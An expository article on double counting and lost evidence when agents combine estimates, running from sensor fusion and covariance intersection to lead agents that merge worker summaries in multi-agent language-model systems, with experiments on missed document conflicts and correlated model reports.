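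4. The truck treats it as new evidence and combines it with its own estimate of 10. The precisions add up to 3, so the truck gets 10.67 metres with a variance of 0.33.

The result is the average of 10, 10 and 12, because the car's estimate already included the truck's measurement. The actual variance of the result is (2² + 1²)/3², or 0.56. The last step made the estimate slightly worse but the stated variance smaller. Engineers call this *data incest*. The table shows what happens if the two vehicles keep exchanging estimates without measuring again.

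| Step | Times counted: truck's measurement, car's measurement | Stated variance | Actual variance | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car combines both measurements | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Truck adds the car's message | 2, 1 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 87% |
| Car adds the truck's message | 3, 2 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 78% |
| Truck adds the car's message | 5, 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 66% |

The loop can pass through many agents. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) describes the general pattern with a diagram that has a node for each agent at each time. Data incest arises when two paths connect the same pair of nodes. In the example, one path runs through the truck's own memory and the other through the car.

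Forsling and colleagues simulated a truck and a car that track a van as it turns left at a junction. When the truck and car combined their estimates by simply adding precisions, the shared estimate was fairly good at first. As double counting built up, the filter became overconfident and gave new measurements too little weight, so the estimate overshot the turn. This was a single simulated run, although the paper describes the result as typical.

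Trackers can also make correlated errors without exchanging anything. If the van swerves when both filters predicted it would continue straight, both are wrong in the same direction. Interference between two sensors can also correlate their errors. In *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, Graf (2026) warns that the assumption of independent errors routinely fails in groups of robots and sensors.

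### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann proposed a remedy in 1997. *Covariance intersection* combines two estimates $\hat x_1$ and $\hat x_2$ without any information about how their errors are correlated:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}, \qquad P^{-1}\hat x = \omega P_1^{-1}\hat x_1 + (1-\omega)P_2^{-1}\hat x_2.$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the variances, or covariance matrices if the position has several coordinates. The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and engineers often choose it to minimize the total stated variance. With both weights set to 1, the formula adds the precisions as if the errors were independent.

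Suppose the truck locates the van well from east to west and the car locates it well from north to south. By symmetry, the best $\omega$ is one half:

| Variance | Truck alone | Car alone | Precisions added | Covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| North–south | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Both methods put the van in the same place, but covariance intersection gives twice the variance. If the errors are independent, the true variance is 0.8 in each direction, so covariance intersection leaves half the available precision unused. Its east–west variance, 1.6, is even larger than the truck's own.

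With only one coordinate, covariance intersection never lowers the variance below that of the better report. Forsling and colleagues show that, given variances of 1 and 4, it keeps the first estimate and ignores the second. In step 2 above, the car would have stated a variance of 1 instead of the correct 0.5. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the method treats all data as totally correlated, so it cannot use any independent information they contain.

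In return, the stated variance is never too small, whatever the correlation. For a single coordinate the proof is short. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ be the standard deviations of the two errors. The combined error is a weighted sum of these errors, with weights $\omega P/\sigma_1^2$ and $(1-\omega)P/\sigma_2^2$. Its variance is largest when the two errors always move together, so it is at most

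$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sigma_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_2}\right)^2 \le P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1-\omega}{\sigma_2^2}\right) = P.$$

The inequality holds because the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method can give a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. A tighter bound may exist for three or more estimates.

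### The same rule in log-linear form

The logarithm of a normal density with estimate $\hat x$ and variance $P$ is $-(x-\hat x)^2/2P$ plus a constant. Adding $\omega$ times the first tracker's log density to $1-\omega$ times the second's gives, up to a constant, the log of another normal density, whose estimate and variance are those given by covariance intersection. The log-odds between any two positions are therefore a weighted sum of the log-odds in the two reports, with weights that sum to one. *Fusion of finite set distributions* (2018) gives the general version for beliefs of any shape, which some engineers call Chernoff fusion. Engineers thus arrived at the family of rules in Molavi and colleagues' representation theorem because they wanted to guard against unknown correlation.

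The match is exact if $\omega$ stays fixed. If engineers choose $\omega$ anew each time, its value depends on the stated variances, which are part of the beliefs. But in a standard linear Kalman filter, the variances don't depend on the measurements, so engineers can calculate all the weights in advance.

The guarantee has two limits that matter outside engineering. First, it requires each incoming variance to be large enough. Suppose one tracker reports 10 metres and another 20, each with a variance of 1. At least one must be badly wrong, yet covariance intersection with equal weights gives 15 metres with a variance of 1. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) criticises the method because the stated variance does not depend on how far apart the estimates are. Averaging the two probability densities, which is DeGroot's rule, gives a variance of 26 (the original 1 plus 25 for the disagreement).

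The second limit is that the proof covers only estimates of quantities. Forsling and colleagues write that fusion of other kinds of beliefs still lacks comparable guarantees. On a yes-or-no question, weights that sum to one can even produce overconfidence. Suppose two of the bank's workers each predict default for 80% of the firms that default and 20% of those that don't. They never miss the same defaulting firm, but their false alarms always coincide. Both therefore predict default for 60% of defaulting firms and 20% of the others, so their joint prediction has a likelihood ratio of 3. Starting from even odds, the probability of default should then be 75%, but each worker reports 80%, and the pooled estimate is also 80%. This pattern is probably rare, because workers who share sources tend to miss the same firms too.

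### Subtracting what was already shared

If the truck keeps a record of what it sent, it can avoid both the double counting and the lost precision. When the car's message arrives, the truck adds the message's precision of 2 to its own 1 and subtracts the 1 that it sent earlier. The total is 2, and the estimate is (10 × 1 + 11 × 2 − 10 × 1)/2, or 11 metres. Bayesian agents with recall make the same correction when they give negative weights to older beliefs.

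With more agents, the corrections depend on which estimates each agent receives. In an example in *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), a fifth node receives estimates from nodes 3 and 4, both of which already include estimates from nodes 1 and 2. It adds the estimates from nodes 3 and 4, subtracts those from nodes 1 and 2, and gets the exact answer. Without the link from node 2 to node 5, node 5 can't make an exact correction because it never receives the estimate it needs to subtract. The bank's lead has the same problem with the credit-rating report. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the network for exact correction.

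When the van moves, simply subtracting the information the filters shared earlier no longer works. Once both filters have predicted the van's next position, that information has mixed with their common prediction errors.

Engineers therefore often use partial knowledge of which errors are shared. *Split covariance intersection* separates each error into a part known to be independent and a part that may be shared, and applies the cautious formula only to the second. If the truck's and the car's variances of 1 are each half independent and half possibly shared, the combined variance is 0.75, between the 0.5 for full independence and the 1 for complete ignorance. The *federated Kalman filter* divides the precision of a common starting estimate among the local filters, in shares that sum to one, so that a later sum counts the starting estimate only once.

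### From sensors to language model agents

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) applied this work to AI agents in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*. In each agent, a language model reads a text and reduces it to a simple observation, such as "hateful" or "not hateful". A separate program, which they call a Bayesian engine, then updates a probability and chooses an action.

In Jain and Krishnamurthy's model of data incest, agents work in no fixed order. Whenever an agent receives a new text, it takes the latest broadcast belief as its prior, updates it, and broadcasts the result. An agent may then receive a belief that already includes its own earlier observation and count that observation again. Jain and Krishnamurthy explain this problem in words but did not measure it in an experiment, and they leave its prevention to future work.

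They did prove and demonstrate *herding*, in which all agents after some point take the same action whatever they observe. The agents act in sequence and see earlier agents' actions but not their observations. The proof shows that herding starts after a finite time with probability one, even if each agent also sees a limited number of recent observations. In the demonstration, agents that used the language model Mixtral-8x7B decided whether a user was spreading hate speech, based on observations that were correct 80% of the time. Both published runs ended in herding. One started with a probability of 34% for the wrong answer and settled on that answer.

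If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this can happen after only two misleading observations in a row. They raise the probability of the wrong answer from 34% to 67% and then to 89%. A correct observation would bring the next agent back only to 67%, so that agent chooses the wrong answer whatever it observes. The others therefore can't infer its observation from its action, and the public belief stays at 89%.

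Herding differs from double counting in that the agents lose evidence instead of counting it too often, and their public belief stops rising. If the prior and error rates are correct, a public belief of 89% is right 89% of the time, so it is not overconfident. The demonstration also doesn't show how a language model combines beliefs, because the Bayesian engine combined them.

*On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning* (Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies a chain of agents that are Kalman filters, not language models. The first agent measures a changing quantity, and each later agent sees only a noisy version of the previous agent's estimate. In the word-of-mouth version, the last agent's belief becomes everyone's prior for the next round. In a simulation with three agents, the last agent's mean squared error was 2.73 when each agent kept its own prior and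 2.10 with word of mouth, while the first agent's error rose from 0.66 to 0.78. The shared prior is weaker, so the first agent relies more on its new measurement and passes more new information down the chain.

Da Col and colleagues present word of mouth as a model of data incest, but their agents do not double count, because each agent knows how much weight the previous one gave to its prior and removes the prior's contribution from the message. In the word-of-mouth version, the agents' predictions had a theoretical variance of 2.79 and a measured error of 2.71, so they were not overconfident.

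### Numbers, a formula and known noise

Sensor networks fit the log-linear model well because engineers design them to. The trackers exchange numerical beliefs and combine them with a fixed formula, and engineers know the typical size of the sensors' errors from testing. The design therefore determines that the trackers combine beliefs log-linearly and don't share their full histories. Whether the combined estimates are overconfident depends on the weights in the formula and on how the sensors' errors are correlated.

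Language model agents don't provide any of these by default, so Jain and Krishnamurthy had to add them. They restricted the model's output to a few labels, estimated its error rate from training data, and used a separate program for the updating. The bank could do the same by having its workers report probabilities, checking those against past loans, and combining them in ordinary code. Otherwise, its lead merges three pages of prose without a written rule or any measure of the workers' error rates.

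## Document review by a lead agent and its workers

Lead agents much like the bank's are already in use. Anthropic's Research feature and two coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, let a lead agent give subtasks to workers. Each worker reads material in its own context and returns a short text.

### What a worker receives and returns

In Claude Research, the lead agent analyses the user's question, plans a search and starts several workers that search in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. Lecture slides from UT Austin, which cite Anthropic, list four parts of a worker's instructions: the objective, the output format, the tools it may use and the task's boundaries. Each worker condenses its findings for the lead, and a separate agent handles the citations.

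According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a worker in Claude Code normally starts without the lead's conversation or the files the lead has read. It gets a task message from the lead, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, the project's instruction files. When it finishes, it returns only a summary to the lead. A worker can also start workers of its own, down to five levels, and each level adds a handoff where facts can be lost.

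After the handoff, Claude Code keeps each worker's full transcript in a separate file, for 30 days by default. The lead can resume many workers with their full history and ask them something else, though not Explore, the built-in worker for searching code. So the lead can often reach the history missing from its context, but it has no particular reason to look when two summaries both predict default.

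Workers mostly can't communicate with one another either. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* says that they report to the main conversation and can't talk to each other. According to the technical documentation, however, newer versions give a worker that has the messaging tool a list of other named agents it can write to. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's documentation for a similar arrangement in Codex, where workers have their own context windows or threads and return summaries to the main agent.

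The makers describe little that would show the lead that two reports share a source. Claude Code scans every worker's report before the lead reads it, but for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings. The scan never removes or rewords anything, so two summaries of one credit-rating report would both reach the lead unchanged. In Research, vague instructions led workers to duplicate each other's work. Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) gives more detailed task descriptions as the remedy. These make two workers less likely to open the same document, but don't alert the lead when they do.

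In a 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Chenchen Zhang found that the published material on Codex and Claude Code describes how the systems run but not whether the companies train their models to coordinate with one another.

### Summaries or full traces

The best-known critic of this arrangement is Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Context Engineering* (Antonelli, 2025) quotes two principles from Yan's June 2025 article, *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. The first is to share "full agent traces, not just individual messages". The second is that "actions carry implicit decisions", and that conflicts between those decisions lead to bad results.

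Yan's example is a clone of the video game Flappy Bird, in which one worker builds the background and another builds the bird. Each has only the lead's instructions, so the first might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario and the second a bird from some other game. In an interview published as *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), Yan said that workers should see everything the lead has seen and done. Even that isn't enough for workers that run at the same time, because they can't see the choices the others are making. Yan preferred agents that work one after another, each with the record of those before it. On long tasks this record outgrows the context, so Yan's design also relied on a kind of summary, made by a model that Cognition trained to pick out the important parts.

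Anthropic argues for summaries on the grounds that parallel workers can compress more material than one agent can. Its article on Research, as quoted by Willison, describes compression as "the essence of search". Anthropic reported that a Claude Opus 4 lead with Claude Sonnet 4 workers outperformed Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on its internal test of research questions. Missing history can also be an advantage, because a reviewer that hasn't followed the lead's work doesn't inherit its assumptions and is less likely to make the same mistake.

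The two companies disagreed less than it seemed, because they had different kinds of work in mind. Anthropic's article itself called multiple agents a poor fit for tasks in which they all need the same context or depend heavily on each other. The workers in Research mainly read, and LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* points out that reading is easier to divide than writing, since conflicting edits usually do more damage than conflicting findings.

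By 2026 the positions of Cognition and Anthropic had moved closer together. In April, Yan wrote on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class" of multi-agent system works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but only one writes. Cognition still advises sharing as much context as possible, according to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production*. But one of its successful patterns is a reviewer that starts from a clean context, so Yan now withholds history on purpose in at least one case. This reviewer finds two bugs per proposed code change, about 58% of them severe, according to the blog gu-log. Anthropic offers forks that copy the lead's conversation to a worker, and its guide recommends a single session for chains of dependent steps. It is still more willing than Cognition to let workers write in parallel, as long as they don't edit the same file.

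Document review is mostly reading, so both companies would now let workers do much of it. But Yan warned in the 2025 interview that even workers that only read can return contradictory findings, which the lead must resolve without the full context. In an experiment from November 2026, the contradiction often did not reach the lead.

### Seventy-three planted conflicts

Zhang and colleagues took 11 due-diligence tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of long legal tasks. In each task, agents go through folders of business documents and write a report on the warning signs. The researchers picked numbers that recur across the documents and changed them in some folders but not others. This produced 73 conflicts, five to seven per task. The agents got the ordinary instructions and no hint that anyone had altered the documents. To succeed, a report had to point out the discrepancy, say that it needed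 reconciling and compare the two numbers accurately. A language model graded the reports.

The experiment compared three rules:

- *No delegation.* One agent reads the documents and writes the report.
- *Optional delegation.* The lead can read documents itself, create workers, or do both. It can also give several workers the same documents.
- *Required delegation.* Each worker gets its own part of the documents, and the lead can't open any of them.

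Three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5) each did every task twice under each rule, on roughly equal budgets, which gave 438 chances per rule to catch a conflict. Zhang and colleagues also recorded which agent read each number and whether the number appeared in the workers' reports, so they could see where a pair of conflicting numbers was lost.

| Share of 438 conflicts | No delegation | Optional | Required |
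|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both numbers | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Both numbers reached the lead | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| Both numbers appeared in the final report | 18.3% | 25.8% | 15.8% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Required delegation retrieved the most evidence but caught the fewest conflicts. Most of the loss came when the workers reported to the lead agent. Together, the workers retrieved both conflicting numbers in 301 cases, but their reports contained both in only 106 of these, or 35.2%. The workers may have omitted numbers because they looked unimportant. A worker that finds revenue of 40 million in its own folder can't see the figure of 46 million in another folder, and a good summary leaves out unremarkable details. *Context Cartography* (Wu and Gartner, 2026) describes the general problem that one agent's summary can omit distinctions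 another agent needs.

If this explanation is right, workers should do better when one of them happens to read both numbers. Zhang and colleagues divided the 301 cases by whether any one worker had read both, then looked up how often a single agent had caught the same conflicts in the runs without delegation.

| Who read the two numbers | Cases | Flagged with required delegation | Flagged by a single agent |
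|---|---|---|---|
| One worker read both | 111 | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| The pair was split between workers | 190 | 10.0% | 18.9% |

Single agents caught the two groups of conflicts at fairly similar rates (last column), so the split pairs weren't simply much harder to spot. Delegation raised the detection rate when one worker had both numbers, perhaps because that worker had less other material to read. It cut the rate almost in half when the pair was split between workers.

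Workers left out at least one number in 73.2% of the split pairs, compared with 50.5% of the pairs that one worker had read. Even when both numbers reached the lead, it often missed the conflict. It flagged only 6 of the 35 conflicts in which the numbers came from different contributors, but 52 of the 72 in which a single contributor supplied both. A worker that reports both numbers has probably noticed that they differ, so the lead needs to do little more than repeat the warning.

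Single agents also missed most conflicts. They had retrieved both numbers for 220 conflicts but flagged only 71 conflicts in total, because they didn't compare the numbers they had read. Under Yan's proposal, a lead that received every worker's full trace would be in much the same position, with even more to read. Full traces would probably help with split pairs but still leave most conflicts undetected, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

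### How strong the evidence is

The fall in detection from 16.2% to 13.2%, or 13 fewer detections out of 438 observations, is weak evidence by itself. Even if the observations were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. They aren't independent, since the same 73 conflicts recur in every run and come from only 11 tasks.

The models also differ widely, which the pooled figures don't show. Most of the improvement in retrieval comes from Claude Haiku 5.5, which went from 21.2% without delegation to 65.8% with required delegation. Its detection rate rose slightly, from 15.8% to 17.8%. For GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna, retrieval improved by only 8.9 and 2.1 percentage points, and detection fell by 5.5 points for both. For all three models, detection didn't rise as much as retrieval, and most of the lost pairs never reached the lead.

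Every model had its highest detection rate when delegation was optional, but the GPT models' workers can't have contributed much by reporting conflicting pairs, because these two models created workers in only 9 and 10 of their 22 runs. For each model, the workers' reports contained both numbers for just one of the 146 conflicts. Claude Haiku 5.5 created workers in every run, and its detection rate rose the most, from 15.8% to 30.1%.

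### Evidence that matters only in combination

The log-linear rule can't represent what happens to a split pair. Suppose the bank wants to know whether a firm has misstated its revenue, and one in five such firms has. One worker reads the firm's annual report and another reads its loan application. Each document gives revenue of either 40 or 46 million. The two numbers are equally common in each document, whether or not the firm has misstated its revenue, so a single number has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a worker learns nothing from it.

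The two documents disagree for 80% of the firms that have misstated their revenue. They also disagree for 5% of the other firms, for example because of typing errors. A disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, which raises the probability of a misstatement from 20% to 80%.

| Annual report | Loan application | First worker's belief | Second worker's belief | Correct belief from both documents |
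|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 40 million | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 40 million | 46 million | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Each worker reports 20% in both rows, and each report is correct given what that worker has read. As with the bank's three default predictions, any rule that uses only the reported beliefs gives the same answer in both rows.

The same problem can be written in log-odds. Let $a$ and $b$ be what the two workers find, and let $H$ be the answer in question. Then

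$$\log\frac{P(a,b\mid H)}{P(a,b\mid\neg H)} = \log\frac{P(a\mid H)}{P(a\mid\neg H)} + \log\frac{P(b\mid H)}{P(b\mid\neg H)} + \log\frac{c_H(a,b)}{c_{\neg H}(a,b)},$$

where $c_H(a,b) = P(a,b\mid H)\,/\,\big(P(a\mid H)\,P(b\mid H)\big)$ measures how much more often the two findings occur together than they would if they were independent given $H$, and $c_{\neg H}$ does the same given $\neg H$. The first two terms are what each worker can learn alone. The third depends on the combination, and it is zero when the findings are conditionally independent.

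| Case (base-2 logarithms) | First worker alone | Second worker alone | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both predict default from one credit-rating report | +2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| The two revenue figures disagree | 0 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

A log-linear rule multiplies the first two terms by weights and has no third term. In the credit-rating case, weights of one half give 1 + 1 = 2, which is correct. In the revenue case, no weights give the correct total, because the first two terms are both zero, and any multiple of zero is zero.

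Ignoring the third term makes the lead overconfident about default and underconfident about the misstatement. In this sense, lost evidence is the opposite of double counting. The remedies for one don't fix the other. For example, a rule whose weights sum to one, like the rule behind covariance intersection, would leave the lead's probability at 20% in the revenue case.

More rounds wouldn't help either. The theorems of Molavi and colleagues assume that for every wrong answer, at least one agent can eventually rule it out from its own signals. In the revenue example, neither worker ever gets signals that would do this, even after going through twenty years of documents, although a single reader with both sets of documents would soon find the right answer.

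The workers can avoid this problem by answering a different question. They can report beliefs about the revenue figures themselves, with the four combinations of 40 and 46 million across the two documents as the possible answers. The first worker rules out every combination in which the annual report gives revenue as 46 million, and the second rules out every combination in which the loan application gives it as 40 million. Adding their log-odds leaves only the actual combination, so the lead can see that the figures differ. But somebody has to decide beforehand to ask about revenue. Otherwise the workers must report every number they find, which comes close to passing on the documents.

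The experiment supports only one of the three claims about AI agents and the log-linear model, the claim about missing history. The agents didn't give probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether they combined information log-linearly, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure overconfidence. A report that states one revenue figure without a warning may well sound too certain, but that would be because a contradiction was left out, not because a source was repeated.

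### Strict partitions and stronger models

Required delegation in this experiment combined three restrictions: the lead had to use workers, each worker had its own part of the documents, and the lead couldn't read any sources. The results don't show how much each restriction contributed. Many real systems are less strict. For example, a Claude Code lead can normally open a file itself if two summaries give it reason to check.

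Zhang and colleagues advise against rigid partitions for work that involves checking documents against each other, and favour overlapping access and a lead that can inspect sources. Overlap makes it more likely that one worker will read two documents that conflict, but the lead may double count a file that several workers report on. Giving each file to only one worker would prevent that double counting. Unless the summaries name their sources, designers can reduce the risk of missed conflicts or of double counting only by accepting more of the other.

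All the conflicts were numerical and came from due-diligence folders. A manual check found three cases in which the grader had given credit for a neighbouring comparison instead of the planted one. Zhang and colleagues also decided after the fact at what point to grade GPT-5.6 Luna's required-delegation runs, and they recommend fixing that rule in advance.

The three models were small, and larger models may lose less at a handoff. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) studied a system in which a lead agent passes written instructions to a coding worker that sees nothing else. The handoff lost exact names of input and output fields, which affected about 10% of the programs. Weaker models had more of these failures, and the strongest had none. But in that system the lead writes to the worker and can find out which field names the worker will need. A worker summarizing one half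 of a conflict for the lead has no comparable way to know which details to include. A stronger model might include more numbers in its summary or guess better which ones to check, but it would still have to choose them without seeing the other folder.

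## One document and thirty-two reports

The due-diligence experiment could not detect double counting, because its agents wrote prose and gave no probabilities. Bara asked a language model for probabilities, controlled how many documents they were based on, and checked whether the combined answers were as certain as they should have been. The study used more than 20,000 calls to the model.

### Fictional memos and two formulas

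Each test case was a fictional company. Bara drew its true quarterly revenue at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. An agent then read a short memo about the company and estimated the revenue. The memo's figures were off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 50, and the memo never stated the total. It gave the revenue of one business segment directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. If a memo put the first segment at 200, the second at 60% of that, and the third at 10% above last quarter's 150, the agent would have to work out that 200 + 120 + 165 = 485.

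All the reports came from one small model, in the class of Anthropic's Haiku. It made many arithmetic mistakes, so repeated readings of one memo produced different totals. Every report therefore contained both the memo's error, which was the same in all reports on that memo, and the agent's error in reading it.

The companies were fictional, so the model couldn't answer from memory. To check this, Bara had it guess revenues from the company names alone, and its guesses were about five times as far off as a constant guess.

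Bara used 100 companies to estimate the size of the errors and 300 others for the main test. In the first group, the memos' errors had a variance of about 2,519 and the reading errors about 5,108, so the model's arithmetic added more error than the memos did.

Two formulas then combined the reports into a 95% interval for the revenue, both using the distribution of revenues as the prior. One added the reports' precisions as if all the reports were independent, which is the log-linear rule with unit weights. The other accounted for which reports came from the same memo.

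### What repeated readings are worth

Let $\theta$ be the true revenue. Report $i$ on a memo is $\theta + \varepsilon + \eta_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is the memo's error, with variance $\sigma^2$, and $\eta_i$ is the reading error, with variance $\nu^2$. Assume for now that the reading errors are independent of one another. The reports are interchangeable, so the best way to combine them is a plain average. Averaging $m$ reports divides the variance of the reading errors by $m$ but does nothing to $\varepsilon$, which is the same in every report. The precision of the average is therefore

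$$J_m = \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2/m} = \frac{m}{\nu^2 + m\sigma^2}.$$

Write $v = \sigma^2 + \nu^2$ for the variance of a single report and $\rho = \sigma^2/v$ for the correlation between the errors of two reports on the same memo. Then $\nu^2 + m\sigma^2 = v[1+\rho(m-1)]$, and

$$J_m = \frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}.$$

Since $m$ independent reports would have a precision of $m/v$, the reports on one memo are worth as much as

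$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for correlated answers.

With Bara's variances, $\rho$ is 2,519/7,627, or 0.33. Four reports are then worth 4/(1 + 0.33 × 3), or about two independent ones. Any number of reports is worth at most $1/\rho$, or about three independent ones, because together they can't contain more information than the memo.

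The correct log-linear rule gives each of the $m$ reports a weight of $1/[1+\rho(m-1)]$, so the weights sum to the effective number of reports. Each weight is 1 when $\rho$ is 0, and the weights sum to 1, as in covariance intersection, when $\rho$ is 1.

Copies of one model may also make the same mistake on the same memo. Let $\gamma$ be the correlation between their reading errors. A share $\gamma$ of the reading variance is then common to all the reports, and averaging can't remove it, so it acts like additional error in the memo. The correlation between reports rises to

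$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2},$$

and the ceiling on precision falls from $1/\sigma^2$ to $1/(\sigma^2+\gamma\nu^2)$. Bara estimated $\gamma$ at 0.719, which raises $\rho$ from 0.33 to 0.81.

| Reports on one memo | Effective number if reading errors are independent | Effective number if they have a correlation of 0.719 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
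| 4 | 2.01 | 1.16 |
| 8 | 2.42 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 2.69 | 1.21 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| Ceiling | 3.03 | 1.23 |

Having this model read a memo 32 times gives a system only about 22% more evidence than having it read the memo once.

### From 94% coverage to 26%

With one report per company, the formula that assumes independence had a coverage of 94.0%. The table shows what happened with more reports.

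| Reports | Memos behind them | Coverage, independence assumed | Coverage, shared memos taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 32 | 1 | 26.3% | at least 85% |
| 16 | 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

If the 32 reports were exact copies of one report, the interval would be too narrow by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, and its coverage would be about 27%. The formula therefore did no better with 32 separate readings by the model than it would have with 32 copies of one reading.

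The estimate also got worse. Bara's figures imply that as the number of reports rose from 1 to 32, the typical error grew from about 63 to 84, even though the interval shrank from about ±129 to ±30. After one report, the formula gives the prior mean of 500 a weight of 44%, which reduces the effect of a bad reading. After 32 reports, that weight is 2%, so almost all of an error the agents share ends up in the estimate.

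When each of the 16 reports has its own memo, the assumption of independence is nearly correct and the two formulas perform equally well, which suggests that the model's mistakes on different memos were mostly unrelated. The case with one memo also has 16 reports, so the number of reports isn't the problem in itself.

A second formula allowed for the error in the shared memo but assumed that reading errors were independent, and its coverage was still 86% for 16 reports. If reading errors had been independent, the error variance of the average would have fallen from 7,627 with one report to 2,678 with 32. The actual variance fell only from 9,177 to 7,510. A third formula, which included the correlation of 0.719 between reading errors, had coverage between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of reports. Bara tried this formula only after seeing the simpler one fail, so the result is weaker evidence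 than a planned test. But the correlation came from the 100 companies set aside at the start, so Bara did not tune it to the results.

Because the experiment used only one model, it can't show whether the shared mistakes are peculiar to that model or whether the memos would mislead other readers too. Bara attributes the mistakes to the model's unreliable arithmetic rather than to ambiguity in the memos.

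### The overconfident party is a formula

Bara's language model wrote the reports but never combined any, so the overconfidence comes from the formula. A lead agent with 32 reports in its context might give each one full weight, or it might treat them as a single report because they all describe the same three segments.

The results do apply directly to systems that combine reports in code. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) studies one such system, in which two models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and may revise their answers. A program then adds the log-odds of their confidence if they agree, and subtracts the smaller from the larger if they don't. Across 30 pairs of models and five benchmarks, the combined confidence was too high, even though the program had first calibrated each model's confidence on separate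 data.

Elahi and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to held-out questions. The best discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. In one of the two main comparisons, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.100 to 0.055. If Bara's formula for two reports applied here, a weight of 0.65 would correspond to a correlation of 0.54. But part of the discount may have another cause, because the program adopts a model's revised answer only if the model's confidence has risen enough, which favours answers with inflated confidence.

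### Reports that could be copies

To use either of the better formulas, a lead has to know which reports came from the same memo. Bara proved that a lead can't, in general, work this out from the reports themselves.

Take a yes-or-no question with even prior odds and two reports, each of which is right with probability $p$. Both say yes. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability of yes is $p$. If the reports are independent, it is

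$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}.$$

For $p = 0.7$, the correct answer is 0.70 for copies and 0.845 for independent reports. As with the bank's three predictions, a rule that sees only the reports gives the same answer in both cases. Even if the rule knows $p$, that answer is off by at least half the difference in one of them, which is

$$\delta(p) = \frac{p(1-p)(2p-1)}{2\,[p^2+(1-p)^2]},$$

or 0.072 for $p = 0.7$. Choosing the answer at random doesn't help, because the same bound then holds for the expected error.

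A lead can avoid being overconfident on average, even though the theorem rules out being right in every case. Suppose a lead knows that half of all the pairs it receives are copies. Copies always agree, while independent reports agree only 58% of the time, so 63% of the agreeing pairs are copies. When a pair agrees, the lead should therefore give its answer with 75.3% confidence. That is too confident for copies and not confident enough for independent pairs, but it is well calibrated overall, because the lead will be right in 75.3% of such cases. The lead needs an estimate of how often reports are copies, which designers could get by tracing the sources of a sample of past reports.

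Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a related result that does not depend on copying. They assume that agents built on similar models share an internal representation of each item, and that their answers reflect the truth only through this representation. The pattern of answers is then the same whether the representation tracks the truth well or badly, so no statistic computed from the answers can distinguish a correct consensus from a false one. If the representation misses something relevant, adding agents also cannot reduce the error rate below a certain floor. In their example, three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers. The nominations alone are compatible with human experts accepting all 200 or none of them. To find out how good the reviewers are, experts have to judge the nominated papers, and a random sample of the others to see what the reviewers missed.

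### Similar wording and separate sources

A lead could try to recognise copies by their wording. Bara tested a method that turns each report's explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups reports whose embeddings are close enough and counts each group as one report.

For each of 200 companies, Bara compared four reports on one memo with four reports on four different memos. A program replaced the agents' explanations with ready-made text that made the four reports sound either alike or different, whatever their sources. The change in wording raised the average number of groups by 1.43. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

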